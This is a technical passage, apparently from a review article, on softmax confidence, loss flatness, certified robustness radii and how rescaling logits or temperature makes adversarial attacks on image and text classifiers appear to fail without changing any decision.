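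A dataset with contradictory labels at a single input could be an unusual case, so Opazo also measured the size of the missing term in trained networks. He used 2,048 test images and five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. For each of the 10,240 network-image pairs, he moved the features by a fraction $\Delta$ of their length in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and compared the rise in the loss with the curvature term alone.

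| Feature change $\Delta$ | Pairs whose loss rose more than the curvature term | Gradient term divided by curvature term (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 100% | 1,060 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 106 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10.6 |
| 0.003 | 100% | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 98.3% | 1.06 |

The gradient term increasingly dominates as the step gets smaller, so the curvature term is least adequate over the short distances that a local guarantee is meant to cover. At a tolerance of 0.1, the radius computed from curvature alone allowed a rise larger than the tolerance for 24.4% of the pairs. These tests moved the features directly, and there may be no small change to the pixels that produces the same movement. The tests show that the omitted gradient term is large in trained networks, but they do not measure how easily an attacker could exploit it.

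### A bound that keeps the gradient

Opazo restores the gradient term and also replaces the weight norm. A guarantee about a classifier should not depend on how its weights are written down, but the weight norm does. Adding the same vector to every class's weights adds the same amount to every logit, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but can make $\|w\|^2$, and with it $\kappa$, arbitrarily large. A standard convention sets one class's weights to zero by subtracting them from all the others, and on average this doubles $\kappa$ compared with weights centred on zero. The discrepancy was small in the trained ResNets before any such subtraction, with $\kappa$ starting 10 to 12% above its centred value and moving towards it during training.

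The differences between the classes' weight vectors don't change under such a shift. Let $D$ be the largest distance between any two of them, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features. For any feature change $d$, the repaired bound is

$$\ell(\phi + d) - \ell(\phi) \;\le\; \|g\|\,\|d\| \;+\; \frac{D^2}{8}\,\|d\|^2$$

The constant comes from interpreting the softmax Jacobian as a covariance matrix. The curvature of the loss in a direction $u$ is the variance of $u \cdot w_C$, where the class $C$ is drawn at random with the softmax probabilities and $w_C$ is that class's weight vector. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, and the range here is at most $D$, so the curvature is at most $D^2/4$. The factor of $1/2$ in the Taylor expansion makes the constant $D^2/8$. Because the curvature limit holds at every point of feature space, the bound doesn't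 require the point to be a minimum or the feature length to exceed some threshold, and it has no remainder term.

On the trained ResNets, the bound held for all 71,680 changes Opazo tried. At $\Delta = 0.00001$ it was typically 4% above the actual rise, but at $\Delta = 0.01$ it was 38 times too high.

Solving for a tolerance $\epsilon$ gives the certified feature radius

$$\rho = \frac{2\epsilon}{\|g\| + \sqrt{\|g\|^2 + D^2\epsilon/2}}$$

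and dividing by $L$ converts it into an input radius. The radius is largest when the gradient is zero. Then the denominator is $D\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$, and

$$\rho_{\max} = \frac{2\epsilon}{D\sqrt{\epsilon/2}} = \frac{2\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{D}$$

The certified radius cannot exceed this ceiling, however confident the prediction is. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten multiplies $D$ by ten and divides the ceiling by ten.

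The ceiling that Walter and colleagues obtained contains no weights. The difference points to a second gap in their bound. The weight change $\Delta wA$ has length $\Delta\|w\|$, so the third-order term of the expansion should grow with the cube of the weight norm, just as the second-order term grows with its square. However, the published cubic term omits the weight norm.

The omission matters most for very confident predictions. In the toy classifier at scale 1000, we can add a second input coordinate, fixed at 0.9, that affects neither logit and only keeps the feature vector from becoming short. Moving the first coordinate from 0.04 to −0.01 then raises the loss from almost zero to 10, but the published expression allows a rise of about 0.00003. Restoring the gradient term barely changes this figure, because the gradient at the starting point is almost zero.

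The repaired bound avoids this mistake but is very conservative. In the earlier linear model with an input 0.1 from the decision boundary, the features are the pixels and $D$ equals the logit scale. A correct decision cannot flip while the loss is below $\ln 2$, so setting the tolerance to $\ln 2$ minus the current loss makes the loss guarantee a decision guarantee.

| Logit scale | Confidence | Certified distance | True distance to the boundary |
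|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.100 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 0.097 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.024 | 0.1 |
| 1000 | almost exactly 1 | 0.0024 | 0.1 |

Raising confidence by rescaling makes the certificate worse but doesn't move the boundary. At scale 1, the loss is nearly linear between the input and the boundary, so the bound is almost exact. At scale 1000, the loss is flat for most of that distance and then bends sharply. The bound is looser because it must hold wherever the bend occurs.

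### What remains of the claim about confidence

A weaker version of the claim holds for correct predictions by a single network. With two classes, the feature gradient has length $(1-p)D$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class. With more classes, its length is at most $(1-p)D$. At fixed weights, higher confidence therefore means a smaller gradient and a larger certified radius. With two classes and a tolerance of 0.1, the radius is 21% of the ceiling at a probability of 0.5, 65% at 0.9 and 96% at 0.99, for any $D$. Going from 0.99 to 0.99999 adds less than 5% to the radius.

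The improvement comes from the gradient, not from the vanishing curvature that Walter and colleagues relied on, because the repaired bound uses the same worst-case curvature for every input. The result also concerns distances in feature space, so if the feature extractor is more sensitive to changes near one image than near another, the more confident prediction can still be easier to change.

For a confident mistake, the result depends on whether the loss is measured against the true label or the predicted one. With the true label, the gradient is close to its maximum and the certified radius is at its smallest, about 11% of the ceiling in the two-class case. A wrong prediction at 0.99 has the same radius as a correct one if the loss uses the predicted label, but this loss is stable only in the sense that the network remains confident in the wrong answer.

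Saturation does create a flat stretch in the loss that the repaired bound does not capture. In the toy classifier at scale 1000, the input at 0.04 can move by about 0.038 before the loss rises by 0.1, but the bound certifies only 0.0009. The length of the flat stretch depends on how quickly the logit margin shrinks as the input moves, and confidence alone does not determine that rate.

### Flat minima produced by confidence alone

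With cross-entropy, training can flatten the loss simply by making the network more confident. This also complicates research on generalisation (how well a network performs on new data), where many researchers have argued that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones.

Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, explained why. When the loss is low, the Hessian is roughly a polynomial in the weights multiplied by an exponential that shrinks as the weights grow. For large enough weights, the exponential shrinks faster than the polynomial grows, so a low-loss minimum with large weights is flat. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights and usually improves generalisation, should therefore make the minimum sharper.

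His experiments were consistent with this. In logistic regression on handwritten digits, increasing the penalty from zero to 0.0005 raised validation accuracy from 93.48% to 94.08% and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian from 12.26 to 15.84. Both differences were larger for a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, which classified more than 99.99% of the training images correctly with or without the penalty. Without it, validation accuracy was more than five percentage points lower, but the largest eigenvalue was almost 30 times smaller.

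Granziol used the plain Hessian, but relative sharpness, which multiplies the Hessian by the weight norm, has the same problem. Walter and colleagues show that when the prediction is correct and the last layer's weights grow by a factor $\alpha$, the Hessian shrinks exponentially in $\alpha$ while the weight norm grows at most in proportion to $\alpha$. Relative sharpness therefore also goes to zero. They prove that the Hessian vanishes in the same way for several other losses, including the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities. Their proof does not cover label smoothing, which sets the target for the true class slightly below one, so that full confidence no longer minimizes the loss.

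Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, observed the effect during training. They computed each step from the whole training set and tracked the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. It tended to rise to 2 divided by the step size, where gradient descent becomes unstable, and then hover there. With cross-entropy, though, the eigenvalue typically fell at the end of training, even when the step size was so small that the eigenvalue never reached that threshold.

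To find the cause, Cohen and colleagues split the Hessian into two parts. It is approximately the average over the training examples of

$$J_w^\top\,(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)\,J_w$$

where $J_w$ describes how the logits respond to the weights. Late in training on CIFAR-10, the logit margins of the ten examples they followed all grew and $p(1-p)$ fell. Over the same period, the largest eigenvalue of the average of $J_w^\top J_w$ kept rising. The logits were becoming more sensitive to the weights while the loss was becoming flatter. The same network trained with squared error, whose second derivative is constant, showed no fall at the end.

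*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) also found, in large-scale experiments on ordinary image networks, that regularised networks often reached sharper minima, which could coincide with better generalisation, calibration and robustness. By contrast, *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) cites earlier findings that adversarially robust networks have lower curvature in their weights. But it also warns that the weight norm of a linear model grows without limit on separable data, which drives the Hessian to zero as confidence rises. A raw comparison of curvature between a robust and an ordinary network therefore mixes differences in confidence with any other differences in their geometry.

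Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, propose a different measure of flatness, a soft version of the Hessian's rank. They report that it reliably estimates the gap between training and test performance, though for uncalibrated networks this holds only if they are not overly confident. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) studies grokking, in which a network memorises its training data long before it generalises. In a two-layer model, the memorising and generalising solutions had identical Hessian traces, and with enough training data the generalising one had the smaller weight norm.

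The clearest theoretical result comes from Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*. They place $n$ training points at equal distances on a line and give them arbitrary labels, which may be pure noise. They then construct a network with one hidden layer that fits every label with a logit of size $\gamma$, and prove that the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian is at most of order

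$$(n^2\gamma + 1)\,e^{-\gamma}$$

As $\gamma$ grows, this goes to zero. The minimum becomes arbitrarily flat even though the network has memorised noise. This cannot happen with squared error, because earlier work showed that in such networks every solution that fits noisy data exactly must be sharp.

Gradient descent can find such solutions without help. Qiao and Wang trained a network with 20 hidden units on ten points whose labels were chosen by coin flip. In one run with a step size of 1, the largest eigenvalue fell unevenly towards zero over 100,000 steps, although it might have been expected to hover around 2. As it fell, the network's predictions of the random labels became more confident. With 80 or more points and random starting weights, training at a constant step size did not produce this result.

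Qiao and Wang also prove a positive result, and it applies where the network is uncertain. Between the leftmost and rightmost training points with logits no larger than a threshold $\gamma$, a flat minimum limits how sharply the learned function can bend. The limit includes the factor

$$\frac{n}{n_\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

where $n_\gamma$ is the number of those uncertain points and $p$ is the confidence at the threshold. If the threshold corresponds to a confidence of 0.9, the second fraction is about 11. At 0.999 it is about 1,000, and flatness hardly constrains the function at all.

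## Guarantees that turn a margin into a stable decision

A bound on the loss protects a decision only indirectly, by keeping the loss below $\ln 2$. A more direct method is to calculate how far the logits must move before another class overtakes the predicted one.

### The flip inequality

Let $a$ be the predicted class, $m$ the logit margin and $\Delta$ the vector of changes in the logits when the input changes. If another class $b$ catches up with $a$, then $z_b + \Delta_b \ge z_a + \Delta_a$, which rearranges to

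$$z_a - z_b \le \Delta_b - \Delta_a$$

The left side is at least $m$, because no other class started with a higher logit than the runner-up. The right side is at most $|\Delta_a| + |\Delta_b|$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of two absolute values is at most $\sqrt2$ times the square root of the sum of their squares, and that root cannot exceed the length of the whole vector $\Delta$. A change of class therefore requires

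$$m \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|$$

Kalita and Singh prove this inequality and show that no smaller constant works. In the cat example, where the margin is 1, lowering the cat logit by 0.5 and raising the dog logit by 0.5 produces a tie. This displacement has length $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.707$, and $\sqrt2$ times that length equals the margin.

The inequality holds for every network and every kind of input change, but it concerns only the logits. A guarantee about pixels also needs a limit on how far the logits can move when the pixels change.

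### From confidence to a certified radius

Let $L$ now stand for the Lipschitz constant of the whole map from pixels to logits, not just of the feature extractor. An input change of size $\delta$ moves the logits by at most $L\delta$, so the class cannot change as long as $m > \sqrt2 L\delta$. The decision is stable for every input change smaller than

$$R = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proved this result and used it to certify and train networks. A certified prediction is stable but can still be wrong, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out.

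To put confidence into the formula, note that the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the top class has probability $p$, the runner-up has at most $1-p$, so

$$m \ge \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With two classes the margin equals this minimum, and with more classes it is usually larger. In the cat example, a confidence of 0.705 guarantees a margin of at least 0.87, and the actual margin is 1.

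| Confidence | Smallest possible margin | Certified radius, $L = 1$ | Certified radius, $L = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.142 | 0.0014 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.55 | 0.0155 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.25 | 0.0325 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 6.51 | 0.0651 |

These radii are Euclidean lengths for pixel values between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a change of length 3.25, spread evenly, could shift every value by about 15 on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. A change of length 0.0325 could shift every value by about 0.15.

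Within one network, higher confidence always gives a larger certified radius, but between networks the constant $L$ can matter far more than the confidence. For example, a prediction with confidence 0.55 and $L = 1$ has a larger certified radius than one with confidence 0.9999 and $L = 100$. With $L = 100$, a radius of 3.25 requires a margin of about 460, which in the two-class case leaves the other class a probability of about $10^{-200}$.

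Even within one network, the certificate is only a lower limit on the distance to the boundary. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* points out that a Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee that inputs with larger logit margins are farther from the boundary. If the logit margin can change by at most 10 per unit of distance, an input with a margin of 4 may be just 0.4 from the boundary, while another with a margin of 1 is 0.5 away.

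### Why rescaling does not enlarge the radius

Suppose a two-class network gives an input a confidence of 0.99. Doubling the logits doubles the margin from 4.60 to 9.19 and raises the confidence to 0.9999. It also doubles the Lipschitz constant, so the factor of two cancels and $R$ stays the same. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *LiST* about temperature scaling, which divides both the margin and the constant by a temperature chosen after training to improve calibration.

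The confidence and the constant must therefore be computed from the same logits. If a network with $L = 1$ divides its logits by a temperature of 0.01 before the softmax, the scaled logits have a constant of 100. The certified radius at a confidence of 0.99 is then 0.0325, not the 3.25 that $L = 1$ would give.

In the earlier linear model, an input 0.1 from the boundary has a margin of $0.1s$, and the Lipschitz constant is $s$. The formula therefore gives a radius of 0.071 at every logit scale, whereas the radius based on the loss shrank as the scale grew. The margin-based radius is less than the actual distance of 0.1 because the factor $\sqrt2$ allows for both logits changing, and only one changes in this model.

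### A scale-free estimate of the distance

A Lipschitz constant describes the steepest slope anywhere, but the slope at one particular input is much easier to compute. Dividing the logit margin by the length of its own input gradient gives an estimate of the distance to the boundary:

$$\hat d(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla_x m(x)\|}$$

The logit scale cancels here too, and softmax saturation does not affect the estimate because the gradient of the margin contains no factor of $1-p$. The estimate therefore distinguishes networks A and B, whose loss gradients were nearly identical.

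In a linear two-class model, the estimate is exact. In a deep network, a similar formula is exact in feature space, because the last layer is linear. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* gives the distance from the features to a tie between classes $i$ and $j$ as

$$\frac{z_i - z_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|}$$

where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the two classes' weight vectors. The distance to the boundary is the smallest of these values over all rival classes. The nearest rival need not be the runner-up, because a class with a lower logit can be nearer if its weight vector differs more from that of the predicted class.

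In pixel space the estimate can be badly wrong, because the slope at the input may be very different from the slope nearer the boundary. Suppose the input is a single number $x$ and saturation inside the network makes the margin $5\tanh(100x)$ for positive $x$. At $x = 0.04$ the margin is almost 5, which gives a confidence of 0.993 with two classes. The slope there is only 0.67, so the estimated distance is about 7.5, although the boundary is 0.04 away. The steepest slope, 500, occurs at the boundary. Dividing the margin by 500 gives 0.01, which is safe but too cautious.

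For the same reason, Tsuzuku and colleagues reject certificates based on the gradient at the input or on sampled approximations of the local Lipschitz constant. The largest gradient within the region would be enough, but it is too hard to compute for large networks. Some designers avoid the problem by building classifiers whose score has a slope of exactly 1 near the boundary. Brau and colleagues explain that the score then equals the distance to the boundary.

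### Networks with a small Lipschitz constant

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is also intractable in general, so researchers usually multiply each layer's constant to get an upper bound. For a small convolutional network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a median radius of 0.012. The median size of the adversarial changes they found was 0.97, about 80 times as large.

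They then changed the training by adding $\sqrt2 cL$ to every wrong class's logit before computing the loss, where $c$ is the desired radius. The network could reach a low loss only by making its margin large relative to its Lipschitz constant, so scaling up the logits no longer helped. The median certified radius rose to 1.02, slightly more than the distance at which their attack had typically succeeded against the ordinary network.

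Chiron and colleagues show how the choice of constant affects both confidence and robustness. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different limits on $L$ and measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least 36/255, or about 0.14. The average confidence is the accuracy plus their signed calibration error.

| Limit on $L$ | Accuracy | Average confidence | Certified accuracy |
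|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 40.1% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 64.7% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 82.3% | 47.2% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 88.2% | 30.8% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 94.1% | 0.8% |

Loosening the limit $L$ made the networks steadily more confident, but certified accuracy fell once $L$ exceeded 4. The margin needed for this radius is $0.2L$, which is 0.2 at $L = 1$ and 25.6 at $L = 128$. A margin of 25.6 corresponds to a two-class confidence within about $10^{-11}$ of 1.

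The network in the last row still classified 32.8% of the images correctly when Chiron and colleagues ran AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of attacks, with changes up to 0.5, so the row doesn't mean that nearly all of the network's predictions are fragile. Some of those images may have adversarial examples that the attacks missed, but the gap between the attack result and the certified result suggests that the certificates are very loose at $L = 128$.

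Chiron and colleagues also developed a training method that adjusts the limit until the network is calibrated. On CIFAR-10 the limit settled at about 35, and certified accuracy was 34.5%. When they also required a larger margin during training, the network remained well calibrated and its certified accuracy rose to 63.1%, but its ordinary accuracy fell from 86.6% to 76.9%. Two well-calibrated networks can therefore differ greatly in how many decisions they can guarantee.

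Much of the recent progress comes from layers built from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Each such layer has a constant of exactly 1, so multiplying the constants gives a much tighter bound on the network's constant. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the matrices orthogonal throughout training and replaces convolutions with shifts of the features to neighbouring positions. On CIFAR-10, its network with 256 million parameters reached 85.0% accuracy and 73.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14. A network with twice as many parameters, trained with additional synthetic images, reached 92.7% and 81.7%.

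A radius of 0.14 is small. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each value by less than one brightness level. At three times that radius, the larger network's certified accuracy was 55.8%. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 classes, a network with two billion parameters reached 57.0% accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14. A version trained for a radius of 1 reached 41.0% accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy.

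Transformers are harder to certify. Their attention layers compute weights from the input and then apply them to that same input, so there is no limit on how much the output can change per unit of input change. Researchers have proposed modified attention layers with finite constants, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Researchers have also applied the technique to other tasks. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), for example, applies it to networks that assign a class to every pixel.

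### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing provides a certificate without requiring the network's Lipschitz constant. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) turns any classifier into a smoothed one. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the original classifier on each copy, and predicts the most common class.

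If the winning class would receive a share $q$ of the votes over all possible noise, and $q$ is above one half, the smoothed decision is stable within

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the value below which a share $q$ of a standard normal distribution lies. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and a vote share of 99%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. The radius falls to 0.64 at a vote share of 90% and to 0.06 at 55%.

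When the image moves by a distance $\delta$, its noisy copies move with it. The proof considers the classifier with vote share $q$ whose winning class loses votes fastest under this shift, which is one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. The winning class then keeps a share of $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q) - \delta/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $\delta < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$. Cohen and colleagues also cite a later result that links this to the Lipschitz certificate. The quantity $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of input change, so it acts as a margin whose Lipschitz constant is known in advance.

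The vote share differs from the softmax confidence because each noisy copy contributes one vote, whether the network gives the winning class a probability of 0.51 or 0.9999. Multiplying the logits by ten changes the confidence but not the votes. A network can give a class a probability of only 0.51 on every noisy copy and still produce a vote share of 100%. It can also be 99.99% confident on the clean image and classify most of the noisy copies differently. The latter is a risk for networks trained only on clean images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones.

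The vote share has to be estimated from a finite sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. If 99,000 of the copies agree in the example above, the allowance for sampling error reduces the radius by about 0.02. Even if all of them agree, the radius is only about $3.8\sigma$, or 1.9. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time.

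A smoothed classifier may abstain when the vote is close. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can't change its true majority class, but can bring the vote close enough to a tie to force many abstentions. The guarantee also doesn't cover the original network, whose prediction on a single noise-free image may still be easy to flip.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified correct predictions for 37% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 1. The 2026 network of Hu and colleagues reached 22.4%, but its certificate holds with certainty and requires only one run of the network.

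### A certificate for ordinary image changes

Kalita and Singh replace the Lipschitz constant with measured changes in the logits. Their certificate covers six mild changes: rotation by 2°, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, weak noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. The method is conformal, so it takes its threshold from a sample of images and relies on new images coming from the same source.

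For each of 1,000 calibration images, the method measures how far each of the six changes moves the logits and multiplies the largest displacement by $\sqrt2$. By the flip inequality, none of the six changes can flip an image whose margin exceeds the value computed for it. For a 5% error level, the threshold is the 951st smallest of the 1,000 values. A new image is certified if its logit margin exceeds this threshold. The method needs no labels, and the network processes only the unaltered version of the new image.

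The method guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of new images both receive a certificate and flip under one of the six changes. This is weaker than a 5% limit on flips among certified images. Across 84 runs with 28 combinations of network and dataset, the method certified 23.2% of images on average, so up to about a fifth of the certified images could flip without breaking the guarantee. But only 0.02% of all images actually received a certificate and flipped, and the worst run had 0.3%.

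At the 5% level, the method certified 63.5% of images for transformers on STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, but only 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. When Kalita and Singh applied thresholds from clean images to corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the method certified less than 1% of them, though none of the certified predictions flipped.

The six changes are mild to the eye but large in Euclidean distance. The 2° rotation moves a CIFAR-10 image by 15.2 on average after enlargement to the networks' input size. Even a network with $L = 1$ would need a margin of about 21.5 to guarantee a stable prediction under every change of that length. The conformal method can cover such distances because it considers only six directions of change. Distance is also a poor predictor of how often a change flips predictions. JPEG compression moves CIFAR-10 images about half as far as the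 brightness change does, but it flips 21.7% of the convolutional networks' predictions, compared with 2.8% for the brightness change.

The 5% guarantee does not apply to adversarial changes, however large the margin, because they are not among the six changes and the calibration images contain no information about them. An attacker chooses a change because it moves the logits unusually far for its size.

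## Experiments that change confidence but no decision

Researchers rescale a trained network's logits by dividing them by a temperature or by multiplying the last layer's weights by a factor $s$. Rescaling changes none of the network's decisions, so every adversarial example remains. If an attack succeeds less often afterwards, it is failing to find adversarial examples that still exist.

Multiplying the last layer's weights preserves the decisions only if the layer has no biases (constants added to the logits) or if the researcher multiplies the biases by the same factor. Suppose the weights contribute 1.0 to the cat logit and 0.8 to the dog logit, and the biases add 0 and 0.3. The network predicts "dog", by 1.1 to 1.0. If the researcher multiplies only the weights by ten, the network predicts "cat", by 10 to 8.3. Dividing the logits by a temperature avoids this problem because it scales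 the weights' contribution and the biases equally.

Recent tests on safety filters for language models confirm that temperature scaling does not change decisions. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), fitting a temperature roughly halved the calibration error of two overconfident detectors of prompt injection (text written to hijack a language model's instructions), but did not change their false alarm rates. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports how often six guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, changed their label after the text was paraphrased. Changing the temperature did not affect this rate for any of the six.

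The same paper also grouped the texts by safety score, and the flip rates for these groups seemed to improve. For the model ShieldGemma 9B, texts with a score between 0.25 and 0.75 changed label 50% of the time at the original temperature and 3.22% of the time at the new one. The temperature fitted for this model was 5, which moves every score between about 0.004 and 0.996 into that middle group. The group therefore filled up with texts whose labels were already stable. This means the flip rate for a range of scores can fall sharply without any label becoming more stable.

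### Wider basins, same boundary

To study the loss, Walter and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and made rescaled versions of it by multiplying the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. They then attacked the original network with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps while keeping the total change within a limit. Each attack took 25 steps of Euclidean length 0.001. They recorded the loss of every version on the same altered images along each attack's path.

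The attack was deliberately weak. The original network still classified 90.33% of the images correctly after it, down from about 93%.

With larger factors, the loss rose less between the start and the end of a path, and at the largest factors the rise was close to zero. For one image that Walter and colleagues plot, the loss at a factor of 0.5 climbed steadily from the first step. At a factor of 50, it stayed almost constant over a long stretch, which they call a basin, and then rose sharply at a "take-off point". They found the same pattern in three other architectures and on CIFAR-100.

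A two-class calculation explains the pattern. Suppose the logit margin is 3 at the original image and falls linearly to zero along the path to the decision boundary. Multiplying the logits by $s$ multiplies the margin by $s$ at every point on the path.

| Factor $s$ | Confidence at the start | Share of the distance to the boundary covered before the loss rises by 0.1 | Loss 10% beyond the boundary |
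|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.818 | 30% | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.953 | 39% | 0.85 |
| 2.5 | 0.9994 | 70% | 1.14 |
| 10 | almost exactly 1 | 92% | 3.05 |
| 50 | almost exactly 1 | 98% | 15.0 |

The class changes at the same point in every row. The basin widens, but it cannot extend past this boundary, where the loss is at least $\ln 2$. At a large factor, the take-off point lies just short of the boundary.

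Once an image crosses the boundary, a larger factor increases the loss. In the experiment, the loss typically rose only slightly because the weak attack left most images on the correct side. Walter and colleagues conclude that the basins are too narrow to prevent label flips.

### From 0% to 93% with the same decisions

In another experiment, Walter and colleagues ran a new attack on each rescaled network. This time PGD took ten steps and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The original network classified none of the attacked images correctly. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 100 raised accuracy under attack to 93%, the same as on unaltered images.

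However, every adversarial example found on the original network also fooled the rescaled ones. This must happen if the networks make identical decisions, so the result suggests that any biases left unscaled made no practical difference.

Walter and colleagues attribute the failed attacks to the flat loss surface. But this version of PGD, like the fast gradient sign method, uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. With two classes, rescaling doesn't change those signs, so underflow is the more likely cause. Scaling by a factor of 100 turns a margin of 1.1 into 110, which is above the underflow limit of 103.3 for 32-bit arithmetic.

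Croce and Hein had already run the experiment in the opposite direction, dividing the logits of a published CIFAR-10 defence by constants of up to 1,000. Before rescaling, the defence's computed gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Rescaling alone gave PGD a usable gradient and a much more accurate estimate of the defence's robustness.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Yu, Xu and colleagues retested the same defence. At every step of the attack, their method picks the scale that makes the gradient's main term as large as possible. With two classes, that scale gives a margin of about 1.28, where the linear model's loss gradient also peaks.

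The defence's accuracy under attack was 79.12% with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and 40.12% with the adjusted scale. The second figure is close to the 39.77% that AutoAttack found with at least 49 times as many steps. The adjustment lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points for the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks tested against the same size of pixel change, so most of their measured robustness did not depend on a badly scaled loss.

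But an attack can be weak even with a good scale. One of the 14 networks still had an accuracy of 47.05% after the adjustment, whereas AutoAttack reduced it to 39.76%.

Sometimes an attacker needs to raise the scale instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) examined GAIRAT, a training method that gives extra weight to images near the decision boundary. Multiplying the logits by ten during the attack lowered the GAIRAT network's accuracy from 53.76% to 43.89%. The same factor weakened the attack on a network with standard adversarial training, raising its measured accuracy from 46.73% to 52.61%.

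A larger scale can help, perhaps because of how it changes the softmax gradient. When the logits are close together, all the wrong classes have similar probabilities, so the gradient points towards a mixture of them. Raising the scale concentrates the gradient on the runner-up, which is often the easiest class to reach.

### The same test on text

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues changed the temperature of text classifiers. Their main experiment used DeBERTa, a transformer, on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. Three of their attacks (BAE, TextFooler and PWWS) substitute words, and DeepWordBug alters characters.

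Lowering the temperature raised average confidence from 97.08% to 99.98%. Accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 88.96%, but accuracy rose under all four attacks.

| Attack | Original model | Low temperature | Attacker recalibrates | Attacker optimises the temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.39% | 37.71% | 31.39% | 31.39% |
| TextFooler | 17.82% | 54.35% | 17.82% | 17.82% |
| PWWS | 20.42% | 59.29% | 20.45% | 20.90% |
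| DeepWordBug | 20.11% | 65.60% | 21.64% | 21.06% |

In the last two columns, the attacker changes the temperature only while searching for adversarial reviews, then submits those reviews to the low-temperature model. The attacker uses validation data to choose the temperature, either by fitting it to the labels (recalibration) or by finding the value at which DeepWordBug does the most damage (optimisation). Both methods removed nearly all of the apparent gain.

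The effect also appeared in two other transformers and on another dataset. Under the PWWS attack, a low temperature raised accuracy from 21.23% to 58.66% for RoBERTa and from 21.20% to 53.25% for BERT. On AGNews, a set of news articles in four classes, it raised DeBERTa's accuracy under the same attack from 42.25% to 88.21%, compared with 93.75% on unaltered articles.

Raina and colleagues also raised the temperature until the average confidence on Rotten Tomatoes was 50.00007%, barely above the minimum for two classes. Accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack rose to 32.18%, so extreme underconfidence can hide adversarial examples too. Recalibration lowered accuracy only to 31.52%, but it also failed to calibrate the model, whose average confidence was still 50.00004%. Optimising the temperature lowered accuracy to 21.98%.

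The attacks fail because they depend on identifying the words that matter. PWWS and TextFooler rank a review's words by their influence on the model's output. Raina and colleagues compared the rankings from the original and low-temperature models and found an average rank correlation of only 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

They describe the low-temperature signal as noisy, but rounding may again be responsible. With two classes, changing the temperature cannot reorder the probabilities, so in exact arithmetic, ranking words by how much their removal lowers the predicted class's probability would give the same order at every temperature. On a computer, the probability can round to one with or without a given word, and many words then tie at zero influence.

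### Attackers without gradients

Black-box attacks send a model many altered inputs and compare the scores. They need no access to the model's internals or gradient, but they work only if the scores respond to small changes. The low temperature raised accuracy under BAE, one such attack, by about six percentage points.

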